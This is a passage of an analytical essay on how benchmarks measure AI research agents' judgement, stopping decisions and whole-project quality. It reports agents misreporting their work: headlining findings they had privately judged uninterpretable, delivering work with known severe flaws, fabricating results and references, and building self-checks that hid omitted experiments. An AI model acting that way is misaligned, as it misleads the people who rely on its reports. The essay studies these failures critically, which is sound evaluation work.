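*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses finished papers. It contains more than 30,000 questions whose answers became available after a cutoff date. In the citation questions, a model is given the titles, abstracts and authors of four papers from the same language processing conference and year. It has to choose the one with the most citations, rank all four, or place each in a range such as 10 to 50. Other questions ask which award level a paper reached. The remaining tasks, on where a professor's research is heading and how well models will score on benchmarks, have less to do with the worth of any one result.

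Agents generally did better when they had more steps to explore the evidence, but how much the tools helped depended strongly on the task. Ye and colleagues qualify what a right answer means: "The signal is verifiable, but the target construct is not directly observable." Citations and awards can be checked, but they are only imperfect signs of a good idea.

The model's input includes author names for each new paper and citation counts for papers from previous years, so the model could also score well by favouring authors whose earlier papers were popular, without evaluating the idea at all. Testers could check how much this matters by hiding the names and measuring how far the scores fall.

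*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests judgement at an earlier point, before the research has been done. Its 500 tasks cover four areas of AI and are divided equally among four kinds of decision. The system has to predict which direction will gain momentum, identify the main obstacle in an area and what removing it would make possible, rank options for a research team, or choose a suitable venue for a project. It can consult only papers from before a cutoff date in late 2025 or a conference deadline, and later papers determine the answers.

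The team tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on their own and with several ways of searching the earlier papers. Research agents supported their answers better than a simpler search system did. But their predictions matched later developments only modestly better than those of the models alone, and not on every kind of task. Agents often cited relevant evidence and then drew the wrong conclusion from it. Adding a check between the evidence and the final decision helped. A high score for finding and citing literature would therefore be weak evidence that an agent could judge what the literature implied.

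But later papers only show which directions grew, and a direction can grow because it is fashionable. The models in the study are also about a year old.

Neither test quite matches the ecologist's situation when she has to decide whether one day is worth reporting. *ForeSci* tests judgement at a stage before there is a result, and she already has one. *Proof of Time* is closer, but the papers in its citation and award questions have already been accepted by leading conferences, and their abstracts usually explain why the findings matter. The ecologist has a number in a notebook that may be worthless, and nobody has written an abstract for it yet.

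### When experts disagree about importance

One might object that importance can't be tested, because there is no fact for a test to measure. Reviewers at the same conference often disagree about a paper, and if specialists can't agree on what matters, marking a model wrong may only show that its answer doesn't match the marker's taste.

The objection is weaker for the other two judgements. Statisticians can calculate how secure a result is, given some assumptions, and experts can usually agree that a table without temperatures can't separate the effects of light and warmth. Experts disagree mostly about what matters to the field. But some disagreement doesn't mean there is nothing to measure, just as mediocre thermometers can disagree about a real temperature.

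Suppose experts compare pairs of findings and say which is more important. Each expert gives the answer that the field as a whole would favour with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both give that answer or both give the other one, so the rate of agreement is

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

A judge who always knew the field's answer would match a single expert only a fraction $q$ of the time, so $q$ is the highest score a judge could fairly be expected to get on a test.

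| Two experts agree | Highest fair score against one expert | Majority of five experts gives the field's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 66% | 78% |
| 65% | 77% | 92% |
| 80% | 89% | 99% |

If experts agree only half the time, as coin tosses would, the objection is right and no panel would help. If they agree 65% of the time, one expert's opinion is a rough guide, but the majority opinion of five experts is a good one. Testers can make up for much of the precision lost to disagreement by asking more experts.

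Testers therefore need to measure how often experts agree with one another before they can interpret a model's score. The model judges in *TASTE* (2026), the study by Baig and colleagues that Kanke cites, did little better than chance, but how bad that is depends on how often experts agree. A model that matched an expert 58% of the time would be doing poorly if two experts agreed 80% of the time, but slightly better than another expert if they agreed 55% of the time.

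In Trehan and Chopra's small human comparison, people's answers matched the authors' choice of next step somewhat more often than chance would predict, which is some evidence that people share a view of what is worth doing.

The calculation assumes that experts make independent mistakes. If they all follow the same fashion, they will agree with one another, and a large panel will only measure the fashion more precisely. Experts may also disagree because they want different things. A botanist might consistently favour the insect study and a parks official the flowering study, and an average of their views would describe neither. It would be better to report each group's scores separately, or to say in the question whom the result should matter to.

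*ForeSci* allows for disagreement by accepting more than one answer. Its tasks on future directions list an average of 4.4 acceptable alternatives. Accepting several answers is fairer to unusual choices, but it makes lucky guesses more likely, so testers should report how often a random choice would count as right.

### Asking the three questions separately

To find out whether a test captures these judgements, researchers could collect early results from unpublished projects, including the failures. They would remove any text about why a result matters and hide a flaw in some of the analyses. Models and human experts would get the same material and judge how secure each result is, whether it answers the project's question, and how much it would matter to a named group of people.

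Statisticians could mark the answers about how secure a result is, and the hidden flaws would serve as the answer key for whether it answered the question. For importance, several independent experts would compare pairs of results, and the testers would publish how often the experts agreed. The testers would need about 220 independent pairs for each judge to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge who matches an expert 65% of the time from one who does so 77% of the time. Some years later, they could check whether the panel had recognised the results that proved useful.

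The same systems would also have to run their own projects and choose which findings to report, without anyone asking them the three questions. If systems that answered the questions well also presented sound and worthwhile findings as their main results, a separate test of significance would be enough. In the shadow evaluations, the reviewing subagents recognised many of the flaws in the papers, but the agents running the projects presented small negative results as substantial. If the same pattern appeared in this test, testers would have to score what a system chooses to report.

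## Whether tests capture knowing when to stop

With a result of one day, give or take two, the ecologist could abandon this line of work and switch to leaf fall, gather more evidence by shading some lamps next spring, or declare the project finished and write up what she has. A researcher can make each of these decisions too early or too late, and someone who drops hopeless ideas promptly might still publish too soon.

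A stage test with a fixed end point can't measure any of the three decisions, because the item writer has already made them. Two systems might both answer the analysis item with "one day, give or take two" and get the same mark, even though one would have asked for another spring of data and the other would have published. Giving up is also rarely the best strategy, because a blank answer scores zero and a guess might score something.

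Longer tests can also fail to measure whether a system knows when to stop, because the tester makes that decision if a deadline ends the run. TasteVal required every system to continue until its budget ran out, and the shadow evaluations required a paper at the end.

### What another test is worth

The question of whether to gather more evidence has a right answer if the researcher knows the odds and the resources required. Suppose a hypothesis has a 30% chance of being right. Pursuing it takes 40 units of resources and produces a result worth 100 units if the hypothesis is right, so pursuing it straight away is worth 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10 units on average. Without more evidence, the researcher should drop it.

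Now suppose a quick test costs 5. It comes out positive for 80% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones, so the chance of a positive result is

$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.31$$

After a positive result, the hypothesis has a 0.24/0.31 ≈ 77% chance of being right and is worth pursuing. After a negative one, the chance falls to 0.06/0.69 ≈ 9%, and the researcher should give up. The researcher pays the 40 only after a positive result, so the net value of running the test is

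$$0.24 \times 100 - 0.31 \times 40 - 5 = 6.6$$

compared with 0 for dropping the hypothesis untested.

After one negative result, a second test of the same kind isn't worth running. It has only a 16% chance of coming out positive, and even then the hypothesis would have a 43% chance of being right, so pursuing it would be worth about 3. On average the second test adds about 0.5 and costs 5. After one positive result, a second test adds nothing, because the researcher would pursue the hypothesis even if the second result were negative and the chance of its being right were again 43%.

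This calculation includes the price of the next test but not money already spent. At a price of 0.3, the second test would be worth running. A tester therefore can't mark a system's decision to stop as right or wrong without telling the system what more evidence costs and what a correct finding is worth. The calculation also assumes that the second test's errors are independent of the first's.

### Five looks at the same data

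Gathering evidence until the result looks good creates a different problem. Suppose lamps have no effect on flowering. Each spring the ecologist adds the new dates to the old ones and runs a test at the 5% level, and she publishes as soon as the result is significant. With one look, she has a 5% chance of a false positive. With five evenly spaced looks, the chance is about 14%. (Five separate datasets would give 23%, but here each look reuses the earlier data.)

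The usual remedy for repeated looks at the data is to plan them in advance and require stronger evidence at each. With five looks, a significance threshold of about 1.6% at each keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a more general method, in which researchers set two limits beforehand and continue collecting data only while the evidence lies between them.

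An AI agent can rerun an analysis after every new batch of data, so it can look at the results far more than five times. A test question on data analysis supplies one finished table, so it can't show whether the agent would have stopped at the first significant result.

### Eight agents on a hundred research tasks

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, checked 800 research runs for 45 kinds of failure, including stopping errors. They built 100 tasks from papers in seven fields. In 70 of them, the agent received only the established view and an unresolved puzzle, with no signal of whether it was making progress. The other 30 had a numerical target. Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted every task once, with four hours per run. A judge agent read the code, logs and reports to identify failures. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the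 judge's agreement with the experts was 0.75 after correcting for chance.

The table shows how many of each model's 100 runs had three of these failures. The study came out in August 2026, and newer models have replaced some of those it tested.

| Model (scaffold) | Gave up at the first difficulty | Persisted with a dead end | Found a severe flaw but delivered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Claude Code) | 6 | 21 | 82 |
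| Claude Opus 4.8 (Claude Code) | 7 | 11 | 84 |
| GLM-5.2 (Claude Code) | 9 | 15 | 84 |
| MiniMax-M3 (Claude Code) | 10 | 16 | 84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Claude Code) | 13 | 24 | 87 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Gemini CLI) | 17 | 20 | 60 |
| Qwen3.7-Max (Claude Code) | 23 | 28 | 92 |
| GPT-5 mini (Codex) | 44 | 27 | 87 |
| All 800 runs | 129 (16.1%) | 162 (20.2%) | 660 (82.5%) |

Across the eight models, those that gave up too early more often also tended to persist too long more often, with a correlation of about 0.7. If the models differed only in patience, those that often gave up too early would rarely persist too long. Weaker models probably do worse at most things, which would produce some of this correlation, but it still suggests that these models have trouble telling a dead end from an ordinary difficulty.

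The models differ much less in the last column, which concerns the decision to declare a project finished. Opus 4.8 seldom gave up early, but it delivered work with a severe flaw it had identified about as often as GPT-5 mini did. In one run, an agent claimed that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4% at forecasting energy demand for heating and cooling. In its own review, the agent called the finding "uninterpretable" because the network had barely learned anything. It still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure, although it could have added a fairer comparison with one line of code.

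Agents can also stop too late. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max got a defensible result from its first simulation, then decided that its measure was flawed and kept building better versions. The run ended without a submission.

These rates are rough. The judge's accuracy on each kind of failure is unknown, and Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the group of failures that includes all three columns. They also can't rule out that pressure from the time and token limits caused some of the early exits. More importantly, they drew every task from a paper that reached a conclusion. They can count stops that look premature, but without a set of hopeless projects they can't measure how often an agent gives up when it should.

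### Judging the evidence useless and carrying on

An agent might continue because it can't tell that its evidence is bad, or because it can tell but doesn't act on that. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (October 2026) distinguished between these explanations. They gave seven agents a search tool and eight actions to answer each question, which required combining two facts. In some runs, they secretly replaced the search results with unrelated paragraphs. They sometimes restored the real results after one, two or three searches, so an agent that quit at the first bad result would often have quit too soon.

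After each result, the team asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, so that the question couldn't affect the run. Where the team recorded these judgements, the agents called a broken source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them then. When the software forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

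The agents' choices may have been rational under the basic instructions, which didn't mention a budget or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong. But the three smallest models succeeded 15% to 17% of the time when they answered after five useless results, and at most 7% of the time when they continued.

Zhang and colleagues then tried several ways to make the agents stop at a better point. To see what the agents were responding to, they compared decisions at the same step of a run. They took the probability that an agent would stop and answer when every result so far had looked useless, and subtracted the probability when the latest result looked useless but an earlier one had looked useful. The difference is positive if the agent stops because useless results have accumulated, and zero if stopping depends only on the number of steps taken.

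| What the team changed | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Permission, with the budget stated | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Permission, with a rule in words: answer after five useless results | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Budget stated, with a price for each search | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Software that allows only an answer after five useless results | +0.33 | +0.33 |

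The last row must be positive because the software enforces the rule. More informatively, enforcement also raised average success across broken, recovering and sound sources by 0.026 to 0.097 for the four open models and Haiku.

Stating the budget often raised success just as much, but for a different reason. The smaller models mostly waited until their last permitted action to answer. When the team doubled the budget to 16 actions, those models answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and did no better. A test that scored only the answers would have credited them with knowing when to stop.

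This evidence comes from searches for facts, and most of the models are small or old. Without help, only Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest model, based its decision to stop partly on the evidence. Signals in research are also rarely as clear as a paragraph on the wrong subject. Still, the pattern resembles the last column of Fei and colleagues' table, where agents identified a serious problem but carried on anyway.

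### Dividing effort between attempts

A researcher with several ideas also has to decide which one to work on next. In one of Fei and colleagues' runs, the score was an average over six problems, and the agent did far worse on one (−12.1) than on the rest. It correctly identified this problem as the main drag on its average, tried once to fix it, and concluded that the data were too limited. It then spent the remaining budget on a problem it had already won, raising that score from 0.38 to 0.79. Raising the worst score from −12.1 to −11.7 would have helped the average about as much. But if the data really were too limited, the agent was right to give up on the low-scoring problem.

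Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, made this kind of choice explicit in a system they published in September. One agent writes and revises research plans, another carries them out, and a formula picks which plan to develop or run next. A plan that has already produced results gets a weight of

$$w = Q^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \min\left(\frac{1}{r},\, 10\right)$$

where $Q$ is the average score of that plan and those that grew out of it, and $r$ is the share of the budget remaining. Suppose two plans have scores of 0.6 and 0.3. At the start, the system picks the better one 67% of the time. With half the budget left it does so 80% of the time, and with a tenth left, almost always. So it explores early, when it can still use what it learns. It also drops a plan that scores more than 0.05 below the average of the branch it came from.

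On 12 tasks from *FIRE-Bench*, the system averaged 0.774 with 13.3 attempts per task, while a simpler system that kept improving a single line of work averaged 0.702 with 27.0 attempts. Both used GPT-5 with the same token limit, which covered planning, so fewer attempts didn't mean proportionally fewer tokens. Each system ran only once per task, and without the task where the first system had its largest lead, the averages were 0.753 and 0.727.

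A second comparison changed only the rule for choosing plans. Across eight tasks, the adaptive formula averaged 0.598, always picking the best-scoring plan averaged 0.563, and picking at random averaged 0.546. These were again single runs, and random choice did best or tied for best on three tasks. The results are modest evidence that dividing effort well improves research when the model stays the same.

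However, the system received a score after every attempt. On *FIRE-Bench*, that score measured how well its conclusions matched the original study's findings, which a researcher working on an open question couldn't know.

The experiments don't test voluntary stopping either. Yu and colleagues formally define stopping as one of the actions, but their algorithm runs until it reaches its limits. Their results with different token budgets suggest how much a good decision about when to stop could save, and how difficult that decision would be. The scores below are for PrimeScientist with GPT-5 mini on three programming tasks.

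| Task | 250,000 tokens | 500,000 | 750,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a step in language models ("Flash Attention") | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Computing digital fingerprints faster ("Sha256 Throughput") | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Speeding up a database ("Concurrent KV WAL") | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

On the first task, stopping at 250,000 tokens would have saved three quarters of the budget without lowering the score. On the second, scores were just as flat up to 500,000 tokens, but stopping there would have missed nearly all of the improvement. Scores on the second task varied greatly between repeated runs, so luck may explain some of that improvement. Still, an agent can't tell from flat scores alone whether further work will improve them. It would need to know why its attempts were failing.

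### Whether to blame the scaffold or the instructions

A developer might object that an agent stops badly because of its software or instructions, which would make a bad score weak evidence about the model's ability. Some of the failures fit this explanation. In one run in Fei and colleagues' study, which lasted about 65 seconds, a Qwen3.7-Max agent wrote a hypothesis, announced that it was ready for the next instruction and ended its turn, though nobody was there to reply. The agent seems to have misunderstood who was in charge, since it hadn't tested anything that could give it a reason to give up.

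The instructions may also have inflated the share of runs with a known flaw (82.5%). The published prompt tells the agent to finish its report, reread it as a sceptical reviewer, and add a section naming the weakest point, but not to fix that point. A good researcher would probably fix it anyway, but an agent that follows instructions literally would leave it in place.

Fei and colleagues attribute the problem to the models because the same failures appeared in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. Their design only partly supports this conclusion. No model ran on more than one scaffold, so GPT-5 mini's 44 early exits might be partly due to Codex, the scaffold it ran on. But the six models on Claude Code each gave up early in between 6 and 23 runs, which suggests that the model matters too.

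Better instructions haven't been enough so far. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, agents that knew the budget, the price or the rule itself still didn't reliably base their decision to stop on the evidence. In the shadow evaluations, agents in the pilot runs had settled on an approach too quickly, so Kirgis and colleagues told them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent decided that they had explored enough. The agents still committed too early and left much of their budget unused. *Into the Unknown* found that longer runs didn't reliably help either, and that agents backtracked too little.

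Changing the scaffold works better, as it did with both the enforced rule and PrimeScientist's formula. In each case, though, people made part of the stopping decision and wrote it into the software. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at five useless results for sources that recovered after at most three failures. When a source took longer to recover, the rule could stop the agent just before the recovery. Someone would have to choose a new limit for each kind of research, because an ecologist waiting for spring can't use the same one as an agent searching a database.

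Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on what the score is meant to describe. A laboratory buying a complete system needs to know whether it stops well, whichever component is responsible. But if someone uses the score to claim that a model has research judgement, a stopping rule supplied by the scaffold can change the score without reflecting the model's judgement. Testers should report which stopping rules the scaffold contains.

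### A direct test of stopping

To test stopping directly, researchers would need to include projects that a system should give up on. A test suite built only from published successes rewards a system that never gives up. *AgentAbstain* (2026) is a useful model, although its tasks are not research tasks. It gives agents legitimate tasks that become impossible, unjustified or harmful, sometimes partway through. The same tasks would be fine to carry out with slightly different inputs.

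A test of when to stop research could use pairs of projects that start with the same material. In one, the effect would be real and the system could find it within the budget. In the other, the testers would have removed the effect from the data. A system that gave up on both would be stopping too readily, and one that reported a finding in both would be unreliable. The test would have to accept a well-reasoned decision to stop as a full answer, and tell the system how much of the budget each experiment would use and how much a correct finding would be worth.

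Testers should score the decision by its expected value, given the evidence the agent had at the time. In the earlier example, testing once and following the result is worth 6.6 per project, while always running a second test after a negative result is worth 3.5. If testers looked only at project outcomes, luck would easily hide this difference. With a different set of projects for each system, they would need about 1,700 projects per system to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

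Testers should also vary the budget without changing the evidence. An agent may reasonably stop at a different point, because a larger budget can make more exploration worthwhile. But an agent that always answers on its last permitted action, as Zhang and colleagues' smaller models did, is stopping because of the limit rather than the evidence. In the fly study, most agents that had to judge their own tracking submitted a version worse than an earlier one, so testers should keep every version and check whether the agent stopped on its best.

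It would take few resources to test whether repeated looks at data lead an agent to report too many false findings. Testers could give the agent batches of simulated data with no real effect, let it decide when to report, and count the false findings. If its false-positive rate were 14% instead of the intended 5%, about 65 such projects would give an 80% chance of detecting the excess. The logs would record how many times the agent looked at the data.

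To address the objection about scaffolds, testers should run each model in at least two scaffolds and under three conditions: with plain instructions, with instructions that state the costs and allow it to give up, and with an enforced stopping rule. If the fuller instructions remove most of the errors, the original test was badly worded. If only the enforced rule helps, the model still can't decide when to stop, even though a developer could build a system that does.

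Simulated dead ends may be easier to recognise than real ones, so some of the projects should come from work that laboratories have abandoned. These would be harder to mark, because a team may give up when its grant ends or its only microscope breaks, even if the project is still promising. Independent experts would have to read the records and say when they would have stopped, and the testers would leave out projects on which the experts couldn't agree.

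## Whether whole projects can be scored reliably

The decisions between stages, including the decision to stop, appear only in whole projects, which are hard to score reliably. A test can cover everything a researcher does and still measure it badly if the score depends too much on which projects the testers picked, who graded them or what software the model ran in. Suppose a university judged the ecologist on a single project. If a late frost killed that year's blossom, or the professor who graded her report disliked surveys, her mark would be poor evidence of how good a researcher she is.

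Tests of separate stages average out much of this luck over hundreds or thousands of items. If tests of whole projects can't do the same, a precise score for part of the ability may be more useful than a nearly random score for all of it.

### What a run of failures shows

If a system completes each project with probability $p$, it fails $n$ projects in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with no successes:

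$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Projects attempted, none successful | True success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Judging by the count alone, the two rejections in the shadow evaluations could have come from a system that succeeds three times in four. The graders' comments make that hard to believe, because neither paper was close to acceptable, but comments on two papers don't measure the system's success rate. The table's figures also hold only if the projects are a random sample of the research the testers care about, but testers tend to pick projects that run entirely on a computer and have an expert willing to help.

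### Twenty-three science tasks per pupil

Schools had the same problem when they began to replace multiple-choice science questions with hands-on tasks. In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) studied fifth- and sixth-grade pupils who did three such tasks. The pupils found out which of three paper towels held the most water, used batteries and bulbs to work out what was inside six sealed boxes, and tested whether sow bugs prefer damp or dry places.

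The expected problem was that raters would disagree, but they hardly did. The scores were unreliable because a pupil who did well with the paper towels often did badly with the bugs. In one analysis of 50 pupils, this unevenness accounted for 82% of the variation in scores, and a single task had a reliability of only 0.15. Averaging $n$ tasks raises the reliability to

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho_1}{1+(n-1)\rho_1}$$

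where $\rho_1$ is the reliability of one task. With $\rho_1 = 0.15$, a pupil needs about 23 tasks to get a score with a reliability of 0.80.

Pupils in a California state test needed only 8 tasks for dependable scores. Shavelson and colleagues suggest that this may be because the test prescribed the steps, though the pupils were also different. If the prescribed steps were the reason, scripting the projects in a research benchmark would make its scores more dependable by removing decisions the benchmark was meant to include.

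Adding more tasks may not be enough to make scores reliable. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, by the same researchers, acknowledges a criticism of their 1993 result. Pupils usually do each task once, so a bad day looks the same as a weakness at that task. When 26 of the pupils did two tasks in both May and October, 59% of the variation in scores came from some pupils doing better on one task in May and on the other in October. Testers should therefore run an AI system on the same project more than once.

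The figure of 23 tasks is only a rough guide for AI. Models released over several years differ more than pupils in the same grade do, so fewer projects might be enough to tell an old model from a new one, but it could take many more to tell apart two of the current leading models.

### Two committees and one paper

The raters of the school tasks had training and a scoring guide, and many of the tasks had right answers. Reviewers of research papers have to judge merit with much less guidance.

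The NeurIPS conference has twice measured how often two committees disagree about whether to accept the same paper. In 2014, the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. Their paper, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers compared (26%). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment from 2021, in which the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23%). If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35%.

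In 2021, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. They agreed even less about the best papers, which are the ones a test of discovery most needs to identify. One committee chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists.

Rejections were more consistent. A paper that one committee rejected had only a 15% chance of acceptance by the other. But a developer with a stack of such papers would still probably get one in. With ten, the chance of at least one acceptance is

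$$1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 0.80$$

assuming that the decisions are independent and the papers are as good as typical human rejects. This is why an acceptance means little unless the developer also says how many papers it submitted.

The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.59, which measures how reliable one committee's score is. By the formula used for school tasks, averaging three committees' scores would raise the reliability to 0.81. Most committees had at least three reviewers, so this would usually take at least nine reviewers per paper.

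### What the paper leaves out

More reviewers won't help if the problem isn't visible in the paper. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three agents write 117 computer science papers in May 2026, using a simple scaffold called ResearchArena. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 topics. An automatic reviewer scored each paper from 0 to 10 based on the text alone. The three agents then reviewed every paper again with access to the code and logs, and the researchers themselves checked for false claims.

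| Agent | Score from paper alone | Score with code and logs | Papers that didn't match the work | Papers with fake references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

Claude Code's papers scored about the same as the average human submission to a top conference (5.42) when judged on their text alone. Judging the code and logs as well reduced its lead over Codex from 0.52 points to 0.09. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top venue.

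The drop isn't entirely due to the logs, because the second set of reviews also came from different models with different instructions, and each agent reviewed its own papers as well as the others'. The first reviewer was also weak. On 200 human papers, it scored accepted papers only 0.25 points higher on average than rejected ones. Judging by the spread of its scores, it would score a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one only about 60% of the time. Still, the human checks against the files support the general point, which fits Luo and colleagues' finding that an auditor with only the paper did little better than chance.

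An earlier benchmark, *MLR-Bench* (2025), told agents not to use synthetic results or make up data. According to *Into the Unknown*, coding agents still produced fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of the benchmark's tasks. Those agents are now well out of date, but the result explains why later testers began to check whether work was honest before judging its quality.

### Fifteen directions from scientists

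*Into the Unknown* (October 2026) gives graders of open research something closer to a school scoring guide. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. As far as they knew, nobody had published any of these follow-ups. A model turned the conditions into detailed criteria, and the scientists made 112 edits to the instructions and criteria. One edit changed a project's requirement from improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions to improvement on at least four.

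In some directions, the agent has to develop a better method, such as one that reconstructs a function from fewer measurements. In about half, it has to answer a more open question, such as how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails. The agent gets the original paper with its code and data, and sees all the conditions in advance. It chooses its own methods and experiments. There is no time limit, and the testers relaunch the agent up to five times if it judges its work incomplete.

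A paper has to pass three gates:

1. **Integrity:** the claims match the code and logs, and the agent hasn't made up results.
2. **Completeness:** the agent has supplied every required part of the paper, code and records.
3. **Sufficiency:** the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

GPT-6 Astra judged every paper four times, and a criterion counted as met only if at least three of the verdicts were positive. Nine agents each attempted all 15 projects, producing 135 papers. No paper passed all three gates, and 114 failed on integrity. The running times in the table come from *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), which re-analysed the same papers.

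| Agent | Integrity criteria met | Other criteria met | Papers passing integrity (of 15) | Complete papers | Papers meeting at least 90% of success criteria | Median hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 1 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7.0 |
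| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.9 |

With 15 projects, each agent's true rate of valid papers could be as high as 18%. Pooling all 135 papers would lower this limit to about 2%, but it would then apply to the average of nine very different agents, which all worked on the same 15 projects.

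The sample is also small for comparing agents. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity gate on 11 papers and GPT-5.6 Sol on 6. If the two were equally likely to pass, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in seven (treating the papers as independent). The team would have needed about 34 projects to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

### Research ability or paperwork

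GPT-6 Astra met 97.8% of the integrity criteria and 83.6% of the rest, yet produced no valid paper. This is partly because a valid paper must meet every criterion, and this test has an unusually large number of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' totals work out to about 79 criteria per paper, of which about 18 concern integrity. If failures were independent, a system that met 83.6% of the other 61 would meet them all less than once in 50,000 papers. Even a system that met 98% would do so only 29% of the time. A score of zero therefore can't show whether a system is nearly good enough or far from it.

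Some of the criteria also concern paperwork. A project might require a timestamped plan written before the main experiments, for instance, or a separate log for each repeated run, though a scientist could make a discovery without either. Inadequate files or records were the most common failure outside the integrity gate, occurring in 128 of the 135 papers.

Paperwork was only one reason for the zeros. Across all agents, 83 papers missed the scientific targets, and 104 had inadequate analysis or explanation. Astra's papers missed the targets on 9 of the 15 projects, so perfect records could have made at most six of its papers valid. Records also matter for the science, because nobody can check the numbers without them. And since the agents knew all the requirements in advance, failing to meet them is at least evidence of poor attention to instructions.

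The integrity gate raises a similar question because it treats small and large errors alike. The judge failed papers that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repeated runs when there were nine. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and found 53 unsupported ones. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six had no recorded source, though the agent may have calculated them without saving the results. Misreporting a number can still ruin a finding, for example when the agent credits its own method with the baseline's result, but a developer would fix this differently from the invention of data.

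Many human papers might fail such a gate too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention statcheck, a program that recalculates the statistics in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers it checked. *Into the Unknown* has no human papers for comparison, so nobody knows how often a competent scientist would pass. The strict gates probably measure both research ability and compliance. To separate them, the scientists could mark which conditions are essential to the finding, and the testers could report those separately from the record-keeping. Lowering the threshold to 90% would work less well, because the unmet 10% might include the one result that mattered.

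### Checking the judge

The team compared its automatic judge with the scientists, who reviewed anonymous papers from three of the agents. The judge agreed with all 41 of their judgements on whether a paper had met its direction. The criteria covered 94% of the major weaknesses the scientists listed, and the judge agreed on 83% of those. For criticisms of scientific quality and impact, the figures fell to 75% and 64%. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method, but the judge had given that paper full credit for engaging with the literature.

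This is good evidence that the judge detects most of what scientists dislike, but weaker evidence that it is right when it fails a paper. The comparison started from the scientists' criticisms, so a judge that failed everything would agree with all of them.

The official judge may be strict. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and criteria, it passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge had passed 6. Each judge graded consistently, so running the same judge four times wouldn't have revealed the difference. Both gave OpenAI's agents the best integrity scores, which makes it less likely that Astra ranked first only because the judge was the same model. But nobody has established which judge is more accurate on the papers where they disagreed.

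### What happened in 64 of the runs

The team also read the records of 64 randomly chosen runs to find out why the papers failed. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of its schedule. It then built a completion check from the same schedule, so the check showed 41 of 41 experiments finished. In 34 runs, the agent recognised that it hadn't met a requirement but wrote up the shortfall instead of trying to fix it. In 21, it replaced required work with something smaller or easier.

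These habits resemble the failures in the shadow evaluations, and an audit of 64 runs is much better evidence that they are common than a handful of runs. However, the audit had no valid papers for comparison, so it can't show that successful runs would be free of these habits.

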